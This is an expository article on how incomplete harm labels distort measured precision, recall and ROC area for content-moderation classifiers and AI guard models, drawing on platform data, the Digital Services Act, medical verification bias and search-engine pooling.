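# Evaluating harm classifiers when most harmful examples are never labelled

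## What a harm classifier is and how its errors are counted

A harm classifier is a model or a set of rules that marks content as belonging to one or more types of harm, such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm. Social media platforms run harm classifiers on posts, images and chat messages. Companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A harm classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each type of harm, or category, and a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs to that category.

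OpenAI's free moderation service is an example of a harm classifier. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) lists 13 categories, including harassment, hate, violence and three for self-harm (promoting or depicting it, stating an intention to do it, and giving instructions). For each text or image, the service returns a score and a yes-or-no mark for each category, plus one overall mark. Several categories can apply at once. For example, a message that harasses and threatens someone falls under both "harassment" and "harassment/threatening". In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block.

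Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system flags the content. On most platforms outsiders cannot see that choice. Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation log, is an exception, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how its automatic filter works. When a user posts an image, Bluesky sends it to Hive, a commercial image classifier, which returns scores for about a hundred visual concepts. A rule engine called Automod then uses some of those scores to decide whether to flag the post. An image that scores 0.96 or more for self-harm gets a self-harm flag, while one that scores 0.95 does not. For sexual content, the rules check for pornography first, then for milder sexual material, then for nudity. Bluesky published these rules in 2024 and may have changed them since, but the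 rules reproduced 92.6% of the flags when Singh and colleagues applied them to 336 automatically flagged posts.

A guard model does the same job for a chatbot. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe one that reads the user's request together with the chatbot's answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, it gives the probability that the answer so far is unsafe, so the application can cut the answer off midway. A single threshold would flag answers for isolated spikes in the probability, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores could never flag a very short harmful answer. The developers chose two thresholds, so the guard flags an answer if the probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. They also note that rules that can't flag short answers still score well on benchmarks, because few of the harmful answers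 in most test sets are short. Similarly, a classifier can miss every example of a rare kind of harm with almost no effect on its overall score.

HaloGuard classifies content only as safe or unsafe. Other guards judge each category of harm separately. The guard in *Shieldstral* (2026) takes the content and a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the text promotes violence, and returns a single score with a threshold of 0.5. An operator can check several categories by asking a separate question for each.

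### Precision, recall and prevalence

For any one category, each message falls into one of four groups:

- a **true positive** is a harmful message that the classifier flags
- a **false positive** is a harmless message that the classifier flags
- a **false negative** is a harmful message that the classifier leaves unflagged
- a **true negative** is a harmless message that the classifier leaves unflagged

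Writing TP, FP and FN for the sizes of the first three groups, the two standard measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. Prevalence is the share of all messages that are harmful, or (TP + FN) divided by the total number of messages. It describes the platform's content, not the classifier, but it greatly affects how hard precision and recall are to measure.

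Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 messages in a week and runs a classifier with three categories.

| Category | Harmful | Flagged | Flagged and harmful (TP) | FP | FN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recruitment for trafficking | 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

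The classifier flags 10,000 messages for harassment, and 8,000 of them are harmful, so its precision is 0.8. Those 8,000 are also 80% of all harassing messages, so its recall is 0.8. For trafficking, it flags 40 messages and is right about 10 of them, a precision of 0.25. It misses 40 of the 50 trafficking recruitment messages, so its recall is 0.2. Prevalence ranges from 1% for harassment down to 0.005% for trafficking.

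The numbers are fictitious, but the last row is not an extreme case. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform with many young users, reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, or more than a trillion in six months. In the first half of that year, Sentinel, its system for detecting grooming, helped its staff submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation. The ratio of reports to messages gives a sense of how rare the gravest harms can be, but it is not a prevalence, because a report may rest on a long conversation and nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

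### Why accuracy does not help

The table omits accuracy, the most familiar measure, which is the share of all decisions that are correct, including true negatives. For harassment, the classifier makes 4,000 errors in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.6%. It makes 1,000 errors for self-harm and 70 for trafficking, so its accuracy is 99.9% and 99.993% respectively. Accuracy therefore ranks the three categories in exactly the wrong order, and is highest for trafficking, where the classifier misses four in five harmful messages.

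The classifier makes 70 errors on trafficking, while a system that never flags anything would make only 50, one for each harmful message. On self-harm the two would make the same number of errors. When harm is rare, true negatives far outnumber all other outcomes, and a system that flags nothing classifies every harmless message correctly.

This matters in practice because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and accuracy is the wrong measure. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should read the phrase as precision and recall. To show what the literal reading would permit, they built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter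 removed 57,000 comments with a precision of 58% and caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but removing nothing would have scored about 94%.

They argue for the two measures on legal grounds, because each concerns a different right. A false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and a false negative leaves discriminatory content online. If a platform publishes only one combined figure, readers can't tell which right it is failing to protect.

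### Averages over categories, and where the threshold sits

A classifier with several categories has a precision and a recall for each, and there are two common ways to summarise performance across them. Pooling adds up the categories' counts before calculating precision and recall. In the example, the classifier raises 11,040 flags, of which 8,510 are right, so pooled precision is 0.77. Pooled recall is also 0.77. Macro-averaging calculates each category's figure and then takes the plain mean, which gives a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.50. The pooled figures are close to those for harassment alone because harassment supplies most of the messages. *Case as Judge* (2026), on a moderation method that needs no training, reports the worst category's recall alongside the macro-average. In the example that recall is 0.2, and it is the only one of these summaries from which a reader would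 notice the trafficking problem.

The choice of average can change a published result substantially. Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 flagged Bluesky posts, about 111 from each of nine categories, and had human annotators judge whether each post was harmful. They report a precision of 0.837, which is in effect a macro-average because each category counts about equally in the sample. But 7.4 million of the roughly 10.4 million flags in these categories were for pornography, where the annotators upheld every flag they checked. Weighting each category's precision by its number of flags gives about 0.95. This higher figure estimates how often a flag on Bluesky is right, while 0.837 estimates how well the system does in a typical category. Flagged posts contain no false negatives, so the researchers measured recall on a separate random sample of 1,000 posts. They found 27 harmful posts, of which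 Bluesky had flagged 6, giving a recall of 0.222 based on very few posts.

These figures also depend on the threshold. Raising it produces fewer flags, which usually increases precision and never increases recall. Lowering it has the opposite effects. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) shows how moving the threshold changes F1. Its guard model sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. On Aegis, a benchmark of user prompts, the largest version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another prompt benchmark, built by OpenAI, the same model scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The most likely explanation is that the people who labelled the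 two benchmarks disagreed about what counts as harmful, in which case the score reflects the benchmark's labels as much as the classifier.

### True labels and observed labels

No real platform can fill in the "Harmful" column of the table above. Platforms instead have labels, which are records assigning a message to a category. Labels come from user reports, moderators' reviews and similar sources, and most messages never receive one.

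The same difficulty arises in extreme multi-label classification, the task of assigning each item a handful of categories from a list that may contain hundreds of thousands or millions. The standard example is tagging Wikipedia articles. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022), in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*, note that Wikipedia has about 500,000 categories and that an editor who spent one second on each would need almost six days to finish a single article. Editors instead add the categories that come to mind. Jain, Prabhu and Varma (2016), in *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions*, looked at the article on the *Divine Comedy*. Editors had placed it in 15 categories, including "Epic poems in Italian" and "14th-century Christian texts", but not in "Allegory" or in "Dante Alighieri", the category named after the poem's author. A classifier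 that proposes "Dante Alighieri" is right, but an evaluator who treats the editors' list as complete will count the proposal as a mistake.

A missing label may mean that someone checked the example and found no harm, but far more often it means that nobody checked it, so it can't be read as a "no".

Some notation keeps the two things apart. For a given message and category, let $y = 1$ if the message really belongs to the category and $y = 0$ if it does not. This is the true label. Let $\tilde{y} = 1$ if the records contain a label and $\tilde{y} = 0$ if they do not. This is the observed label. A missing label is the case $y = 1$, $\tilde{y} = 0$: a harmful message that looks harmless in the data. Both papers assume that the opposite mistake never happens:

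$$P(\tilde{y} = 1 \mid y = 0) = 0.$$

The one-sided error assumption is that every message labelled harmful is harmful, while the unlabelled messages are a mix of harmless ones and harmful ones that were overlooked. How many were overlooked depends on the propensity, the probability $P(\tilde{y} = 1 \mid y = 1)$ that a harmful message is labelled.

Harm classification has far fewer categories than extreme classification on Wikipedia (13 on OpenAI's list, compared with 500,000), but there are too many messages for people to check them all. At one second per judgement, checking the example's million messages against three categories would take about 35 days of continuous work for every week of traffic. Checking one day of Roblox chat for a single category would take some 193 years. Nearly all pairs of message and category therefore go unexamined and appear in the data as "no".

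The one-sided assumption looks tolerable for threats but quite doubtful for rudeness. Jain and colleagues defend it for Wikipedia on the ground that editors are not malicious, and add that annotators could be paid to remove any wrong labels. The second argument applies fairly well to harm, because the labels that are present are few compared with those that are missing, and rechecking them is affordable. The first applies less well, because honest people disagree about what is harmful. Bluesky's moderators apply the "rude" label by hand, but when Singh and colleagues had 112 of those posts judged again, the annotators considered only 51% of them harmful. Some of that gap is probably the annotators' own error, because 109 of the 112 posts were replies and the annotators saw them without the rest of the conversation. Moderators also apply threat labels by hand, mostly to replies, and the annotators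 upheld 89% of those.

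## Where harm labels come from and which examples they miss

Platforms and AI companies get harm labels from user reports, reviewers who check what a classifier flagged, word filters, test examples that researchers write or collect, and random samples. All of these except random sampling find some kinds of harm more easily than others, so a classifier's measured recall depends partly on where the test examples came from. Random samples, however, contain so little harm that a rare category may not appear at all.

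### User reports, review queues and word filters

A user report requires someone who sees the content, objects to it and is willing to tell the platform. An insult aimed at a stranger in a public thread usually reaches such a person, but a post encouraging self-harm in a private group often doesn't, because the members joined to read posts like that. Grooming is probably under-reported because the only witness may be a child who doesn't recognise what is happening or is too ashamed to tell anyone. A chatbot user who gets the help they asked for with a crime has no motive to report the answer.

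Reports also include false alarms, since people report opinions they dislike. It is reasonable to assume that every label is correct only once a reviewer has confirmed each report.

Most reviewers work through a queue of content that users reported or a classifier flagged. Their decisions give a decent estimate of precision, because the queue contains flagged posts. They are little help in estimating recall, because a harmful post that nobody reported and no classifier flagged never enters the queue.

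Auditing the labels may not close this gap. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI audited the annotators who labelled data for its moderation classifier. For each category, auditors rechecked ten examples that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model gave a more than 50% probability of being harmful. They used the second ten to estimate how much harm the annotators had missed. This selection is sensible when harm is rare, but it excluded any example that both the annotators and the model considered harmless.

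Labels from a queue also put a new classifier at a disadvantage, because they don't count harm that it catches and the old one missed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) introduces ModerationBench, a test set meant to address this. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts and 11.9 million of the platform's moderation labels from March to December 2025, and drew 1,000 labelled posts spread evenly over nine categories. They then added a separate set of harmful posts that Bluesky had not flagged. For harmless content, they took 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies. These accounts presumably swear and joke less than ordinary users, so a classifier's false-positive rate on their posts is probably lower than it would be on ordinary users' harmless posts.

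Word filters miss anything not on their list, including new slang, deliberate misspellings and politely worded threats. The ten-keyword filter that Wei and colleagues tested caught only a third of toxic comments. A learned classifier does better, but Markov and colleagues found that even theirs was weak on words with spaces between the letters.

Other simple labelling rules also miss examples. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, researchers labelled 5,000 Reddit posts as sexual or not based on the forum they appeared in. A sexual post in a cooking forum would be labelled not sexual, and a classifier that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong.

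### OpenAI's 2022 test set

OpenAI released a test set of 1,680 texts with its moderation paper, and researchers still use it. Its eight categories are sexual content, hate, violence, harassment, self-harm and severe forms of the first three. All the texts come from public data because OpenAI could not share customers' traffic for privacy and legal reasons. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes a family of guard models, notes that the texts come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and resemble neither users' prompts nor chatbots' answers. An earlier version of OpenAI's paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), reports that only about 4% of the examples are in languages other than English.

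The difference between web pages and real traffic was large. Markov and colleagues trained a model on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on OpenAI's own traffic. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For self-harm, the model scored 0.063, while a version also trained on synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic scored 0.621.

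OpenAI's classifier scored higher on the public test set than on real traffic for self-harm (0.81 versus 0.62), but lower for hate (0.80 versus 0.84). These scores come from different experiments and possibly different versions of the model, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that subtracting a fixed amount from a public score won't reliably give the production score.

Markov and colleagues do not explain in their paper whether annotators checked every example for every category, so a missing mark for self-harm does not necessarily mean "no". Many later users merge the eight categories into "safe" and "unsafe", and treating an unchecked category as a "no" can then cause a harmful example to be labelled safe.

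High recall on merged labels also doesn't guarantee similar recall for each type of harm. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) ran four language models on the OpenAI set. With all harms merged, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 95% of the unsafe examples. When asked to apply one narrower criterion, whether a text contains concrete methods or details that a reader could imitate, it found only 43% of the examples labelled as meeting it. The labels for that criterion are rough, because the researchers derived them from another model's scores, and they matched a version of the original labels only 70% of the time.

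OpenAI still relies on public data. In its June 2026 note on the current moderation model, OpenAI says it tests on both production and public data but publishes scores only for the public data, and it links to the 2022 release. The note gives scores for all 13 current categories, including 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.725 for violent illicit acts. The 2022 taxonomy has no separate labels for these two categories or for three others, and OpenAI does not explain where the labels for those five came from.

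### How recent guard tests choose their examples

Developers of guard models for chatbots face the same shortage of real examples, and they usually respond by assembling a fixed number of examples for each harm category. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 moderation systems on 100 input prompts from each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless prompts. For a typical harm category, the researchers wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model.

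Equal quotas give each category a usable number of examples, which is an advantage over most test sets, but they don't make the examples typical. Waibl and colleagues kept only prompts that were unambiguously harmful or harmless. They also used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to narrow down the synthetic prompts before checking them by hand, so the test set is less likely to include harm that this model fails to recognise. The best systems detected 93–96% of harmful content, which is good evidence that they catch obvious cases but weak evidence about subtler ones.

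The quota was hardest to fill for the gravest harms. Existing datasets had too few examples of harm to minors, and the researchers declined on ethical grounds to write more themselves, so they generated them. For tests of chatbots' answers, they generated all 1,000 harmful examples and checked 200 by hand. These tests have no hate speech category because answers to hateful statements tended to express agreement without adding anything new.

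Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) pooled nine existing datasets, including OpenAI's, in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. Their test set, GuardZoo, has 32,460 examples, about half of them unsafe. The researchers replaced all the original labels. Three language models judged every example, and human annotators decided the 38% of cases where the models disagreed.

Pooling produces a large dataset but doesn't fill the gaps in its sources. The table below covers unsafe examples that belong to only one category. Mo and colleagues reserved a fifth of their main pool for testing, so the third column shows roughly how many examples in each category a test could contain.

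| Category | Examples | One fifth | Effect of one extra miss on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, discrimination and harassment | 2,259 | 452 | 0.2 points |
| Physical harm, weapons and drugs | 1,758 | 352 | 0.3 points |
| Self-harm | 394 | 79 | 1.3 points |
| Terrorism and organised crime | 154 | 31 | 3.2 points |
| Mental health crisis | 132 | 26 | 3.8 points |
| Child abuse | 70 | 14 | 7.1 points |

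A further 5,776 examples fall into several categories at once, so the true totals are somewhat higher. Even so, a ten-point difference between two guards on child abuse could be due to one or two examples. The macro-average, which Mo and colleagues recommend as a reliable way to track rare and critical threats, gives the noisiest categories as much weight as the well-measured ones. They also calculate the category scores only on unsafe examples, so a guard that wrongly flags harmless examples as child abuse does not score lower on this measure.

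GuardZoo also shows how closely a guard's score depends on where the examples come from. The researchers trained guards on seven of the nine datasets and held back the other two, OpenAI's set and a collection of chatbot conversations called ToxicChat. One guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, had an F1 of 91 for detecting unsafe content on new examples from the seven training datasets, and 37 on the two held back. Part of the drop may come from a lower share of unsafe examples in those two, which reduces F1 by itself.

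Smaller test sets can have very few examples of a category. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tests guardrails for AI systems that research a question and write a report. Its test of the final output has 50 examples, of which five concern misinformation and five concern sexual content or sex crimes. Recall in either category can therefore only be a multiple of 20%.

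Guards may also do worst on neglected categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) takes its categories from organisations' own safety rules, not earlier datasets. On Instagram's rules, guards had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. The paper attributes such gaps to developers under-representing some harms. That seems likely, although it's also hard to tell from a message alone whether the sender is lying about who they are.

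### A random day on Twitter

Testing the same classifiers on a curated set and on a random sample is the most direct way to find out how much these choices matter. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for hate speech in *HateDay*. They started from nearly all the tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million, and removed retweets. They then drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label.

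On average, 0.7% of tweets in the random sample were hateful. The researchers ran publicly available classifiers on this sample, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a collection of short test cases that target known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers. They measured average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve). Averaged over classifiers, languages and countries, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random sample.

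Some of this gap arises because hateful examples are rarer in the random sample. A classifier that assigned scores at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful examples, which is about 0.7% on the random sample but 50% on a test set that is half hateful. So 9.4% is more than ten times better than chance, and the drop from 87.2% doesn't by itself prove that the classifiers are worse at recognising hate in real tweets. But someone who bought one of these classifiers because of its test score would get far more false alarms than expected.

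Other results suggest that the choice of examples also matters. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful, such as ordinary insults. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries, and in most samples the classifiers missed it disproportionately often. Classifiers tended to do better where the targets of hate in the academic datasets more closely matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled examples made no significant difference. The correlation is based on only twelve data points, but it fits the idea that classifiers are trained and tested on the kinds of hate that researchers looked for.

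Tonneau and colleagues also used the sample to work out how many tweets moderators would have to review to achieve good recall. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English. If they reviewed only 1%, they would catch 20–40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

Random sampling also has gaps. HateDay's annotators made 720,000 judgements to find about 1,700 hateful tweets, and the Kenyan sample contained only 31. None of the 31 was religious hate, but with so few examples that is only weak evidence that Kenyan Twitter has none. Some harms are rarer still. Markov and colleagues found threatening hate in 0.03% of prompts that OpenAI drew at random, so a sample of 20,000 would have about six examples. HateDay also covers only text, on one platform, on one day, and it leaves out anything Twitter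 removed in the roughly ten minutes before collection.

### The proactive rate

Companies that publish figures on harmful content often choose ones that don't require them to know how much they missed. The best known is the proactive rate:

$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{\text{items the company found before any user reported them}}{\text{all items the company acted on}}$$

The proactive rate is the share of removed content that a company's classifier found before users reported it. It looks like recall, but its denominator includes only harm the company already knows about. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful messages and the company removes 400, of which its classifier found 388 before users reported them. The proactive rate is 97%, while recall is at most 4%. The rate can even rise when moderation gets worse. If the company hides its report button and removals prompted by user reports fall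 from 12 to 4, the proactive rate rises to 99%, although the company removes 392 messages instead of 400.

Facebook's figures for hate speech were similar to this example. In the first half of 2021 it published a proactive rate of about 97%. That October the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which employees estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 3–5% of views of hate speech. Both figures could be correct because they measure different things. Facebook replied that it also shows suspect posts to fewer people, and that prevalence was the better measure and had fallen.

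Facebook estimates the prevalence of harmful content by labelling a sample of what people see, which has the advantage of counting harm that its classifiers missed. But Wei and colleagues reviewed companies' reports in 2024 and found that only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence. Others published counts of removals, which can rise because there is more hate speech, moderation has improved or the rules have changed.

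### What the Digital Services Act asks for

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish accuracy indicators as part of a wider report on moderation, at least once a year, or every six months if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 15(1)(e) also requires them to describe any automated systems, state their precise purposes and explain the safeguards. Wei and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify what data platforms should use to measure accuracy. A platform could therefore choose both the test set and the measure that make it look best.

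The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) standardises the format of transparency reports. It includes a template with a section for automated moderation and its accuracy, and a second template for the written descriptions. The templates have applied since 1 July 2025, and the first reports to use them were due in early 2026. The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. This breakdown is useful because accuracy can differ widely between languages. In HateDay, the best classifier's average precision was 38% for French tweets and 10% for English ones.

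Platforms' figures aren't comparable if they measure different things, even when they share a format. One platform might label a random sample of all its posts, while another counts the automated removals it reversed on appeal. The appeals figure would leave out wrongly removed posts that nobody appealed and every harmful post the classifier failed to flag.

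## What missing labels do to measured precision and recall

The simplest way to evaluate a harm classifier on partly labelled data is to treat every unlabelled message as harmless. Measured precision is then too low. Measured recall is too high if the harmful messages that the classifier flagged are more likely to be labelled than those it missed, too low if they are less likely to be, and about right if the two are equally likely.

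### The two formulas

For one category and one threshold, let $a$ be the probability that a flagged harmful message has a label, and $b$ the same probability for an unflagged harmful message. These two propensities may differ. TP, FP and FN are still the true counts. The derivation keeps the one-sided error assumption, so it leaves out labellers' mistakes.

On average, $a \times TP$ flagged messages have a label. The evaluator counts those as true positives and every other flagged message as a false positive. The number of flags is still TP + FP, so

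$$\text{measured precision} = \frac{a\,TP}{TP + FP} = a \times \text{precision}.$$

Among the unflagged messages, $b \times FN$ have a label on average, and the evaluator counts only those as false negatives:

$$\text{measured recall} = \frac{a\,TP}{a\,TP + b\,FN}.$$

The error is easier to see in odds. The odds of recall are recall divided by one minus recall, which is the number of harmful messages caught for each one missed. A recall of 0.8 has odds of 4. Dividing measured recall by one minus itself gives

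$$\frac{\text{measured recall}}{1 - \text{measured recall}} = \frac{a\,TP}{b\,FN} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{1 - \text{recall}}.$$

The precision error depends only on $a$. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, measured precision is on average no higher than true precision. Measured recall can be too high or too low, because its error depends on $a/b$, which can take any value. If nobody labels unflagged content, $b$ is 0 and measured recall is 100%, however much harm the classifier misses.

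### Three ways to label the same messages

The self-harm classifier in the earlier example flags 1,000 messages, of which 500 are harmful, and misses another 500 harmful messages. The table shows the precision and recall an evaluator would measure with complete labels and under three other labelling arrangements.

| Labelling | Labelled and flagged | Labelled and unflagged | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
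|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated to flags ($a = b = 0.2$) | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Mostly flagged content ($a = 0.9$, $b = 0.05$) | 450 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Mostly what the classifier missed ($a = 0.1$, $b = 0.3$) | 50 | 150 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

When labels arrive for reasons unrelated to the classifier, the labelled harm is a fair sample of all harm. Measured recall is then right on average, though with 200 labels it could easily be off by several points. Measured precision drops to a fifth of its true value. Much of the literature on positive-unlabelled data assumes that labels arrive this way. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, which leaves one main unknown, the share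 of positives among the unlabelled examples. In extreme multi-label classification, *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (Schultheis and Babbar, 2021) assumes that the chance of losing a label is the same for every example in a category. Under that assumption, $a$ equals $b$ for any classifier.

Few moderation systems fit that description. A review queue filled by the classifier itself resembles the second arrangement, where recall looks excellent because almost nobody has reviewed the harmful posts it missed. F1 is also too high, so an evaluator who reports only F1 would overrate the classifier. In the third arrangement, the same classifier appears to miss three-quarters of the harm. This could happen if a platform removes flagged posts before anyone can report them and gets most of its labels from user reports on what remains.

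An evaluator can't detect any of this from the number of labels. The first and third arrangements both produce 200 labels from 1,000 harmful messages, but recall is 0.50 in one and 0.25 in the other.

Measured precision also depends on how old the posts are when the classifier is tested. Singh and colleagues measured how long Bluesky took to label posts, and the median was a few seconds for pornography but 8.4 days for rudeness and 13 days for intolerance. If a rudeness classifier is tested on posts that are eight days old, only about half of their eventual labels will exist, so measured precision will be roughly half of what it would be later. A pornography classifier tested on the same day would lose almost nothing, so the gap between the two classifiers would partly reflect how quickly moderators work.

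An evaluator who knew $a$ and $b$ could correct these errors with simple arithmetic, but $a$ and $b$ are hard to estimate. Weighting by propensities is a version of this correction.

### Why the area under the ROC curve can look healthy

Many papers summarise a classifier's performance by the area under its ROC curve. For every threshold, the curve plots recall against the share of harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flags. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

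Suppose the labelled messages are a random sample of the harmful ones, and the evaluator uses all unlabelled messages as negatives. A share $c$ of these "negatives" are harmful. Now compare a labelled message with a random "negative". With probability $1 - c$ the negative really is harmless, and the labelled message scores higher with probability equal to the true area. With probability $c$ the comparison is between two harmful messages from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to score higher. So

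$$\text{measured area} = (1 - c) \times \text{true area} + \frac{c}{2}.$$

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, prove a more general version that also allows for wrong labels. They credit Menon and colleagues with an equivalent formula from 2015.

Missing labels pull the measured area under the ROC curve towards 0.5, but when harm is rare the change is too small to notice, even if most labels are missing. In the self-harm example with $a = b = 0.2$, 800 of the 999,800 unlabelled messages are harmful, so $c$, the harmful share of unlabelled messages, is 0.0008. A true area of 0.95 would be measured as 0.9496. Precision falls from 0.50 to 0.10 on the same data because it is calculated only from the 1,000 flagged messages. The evaluator counts 900 of those as false positives, although 400 of them are harmful.

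The effect is larger on a small test set drawn from suspicious content. If 30% of the supposed negatives are harmful, a true area under the ROC curve of 0.95 is measured as 0.815.

The formula also depends on the labels being a random sample. Suppose again that the true area is 0.95. Flagged harmful messages score higher than almost every harmless message, so the area for them alone is almost 1, and the unflagged ones must average about 0.90. If reviewers mostly label flagged content, as in the second arrangement, 95% of the labelled messages are flagged ones and the measured area rises to 0.99. In the third arrangement it falls to 0.93. A high area is therefore weak evidence that a classifier finds most of the harm and no evidence that the labels are complete.

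### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have known about the recall problem for decades and call it verification bias. For example, a biopsy shows whether a patient has cancer, but doctors order biopsies mainly for patients with abnormal scans. Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

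These studies usually leave out the patients who had no biopsy, whereas the evaluator in the examples above counts unlabelled messages as harmless. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that leaving out unverified patients doesn't bias precision (which doctors call the positive predictive value) if the decision to verify depends only on the test result. Recall has the same $a/b$ error whether unchecked examples are left out or counted as harmless.

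Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical study of 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. The last column applies Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction, which assumes that patients in each row who had no biopsy have cancer at the same rate as those who did. With this correction, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%. The odds formula gives the same answer. Doctors biopsied 75% of patients with a positive scan and 10% of those with a negative scan, so $a/b$ is 7.5. Dividing the measured odds of 10 by 7.5 gives odds of 1.33, which is a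 recall of 57%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors chose whom to biopsy for reasons unrelated to whether they had cancer. User reports break this assumption because people report messages that look harmful, so reported messages aren't representative of unreported ones. Suppose reviewers check all 1,000 flagged messages in the self-harm example and find the 500 harmful ones. They also check 200 unflagged messages that users reported, and 25 of these are harmful. Counting only the checked messages gives a recall of 95%. The correction would apply the 12.5% rate to all 999,000 unflagged messages, estimate that about 125,000 of them are harmful, and put recall at 0.4%, when the true figure is 50%.

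Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure can depend on very few cases. If biopsies had found one missed cancer in the example instead of five, corrected recall would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which a tenth had the definitive test and the true area under the curve was 0.750. Over 2,000 runs, the corrected area averaged 0.758, but the middle 95% of results ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. The correction removes most of the bias, but the estimate is still too noisy to be much use. A harm classifier with few known misses would have the same problem.

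### Pooling in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines face a similar shortage of labels, because nobody can read a million documents for every query. At TREC, a series of evaluation workshops that began in 1992, they deal with it by pooling. Each participating system submits a ranked list of documents, and assessors judge the top 50 or 100 from each list. Everything outside this pool counts as irrelevant, including relevant documents that no participating system ranked highly.

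Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, found that the pools of documents chosen for labelling probably missed many relevant ones, so measured recall was too high. Comparisons between systems still seemed reliable. Zobel tested the comparisons by taking each system in turn, deleting the labels of relevant documents that only that system had found, and scoring it again as though it had not taken part. The average change in score was 0.5% on one collection and 2.2% on another.

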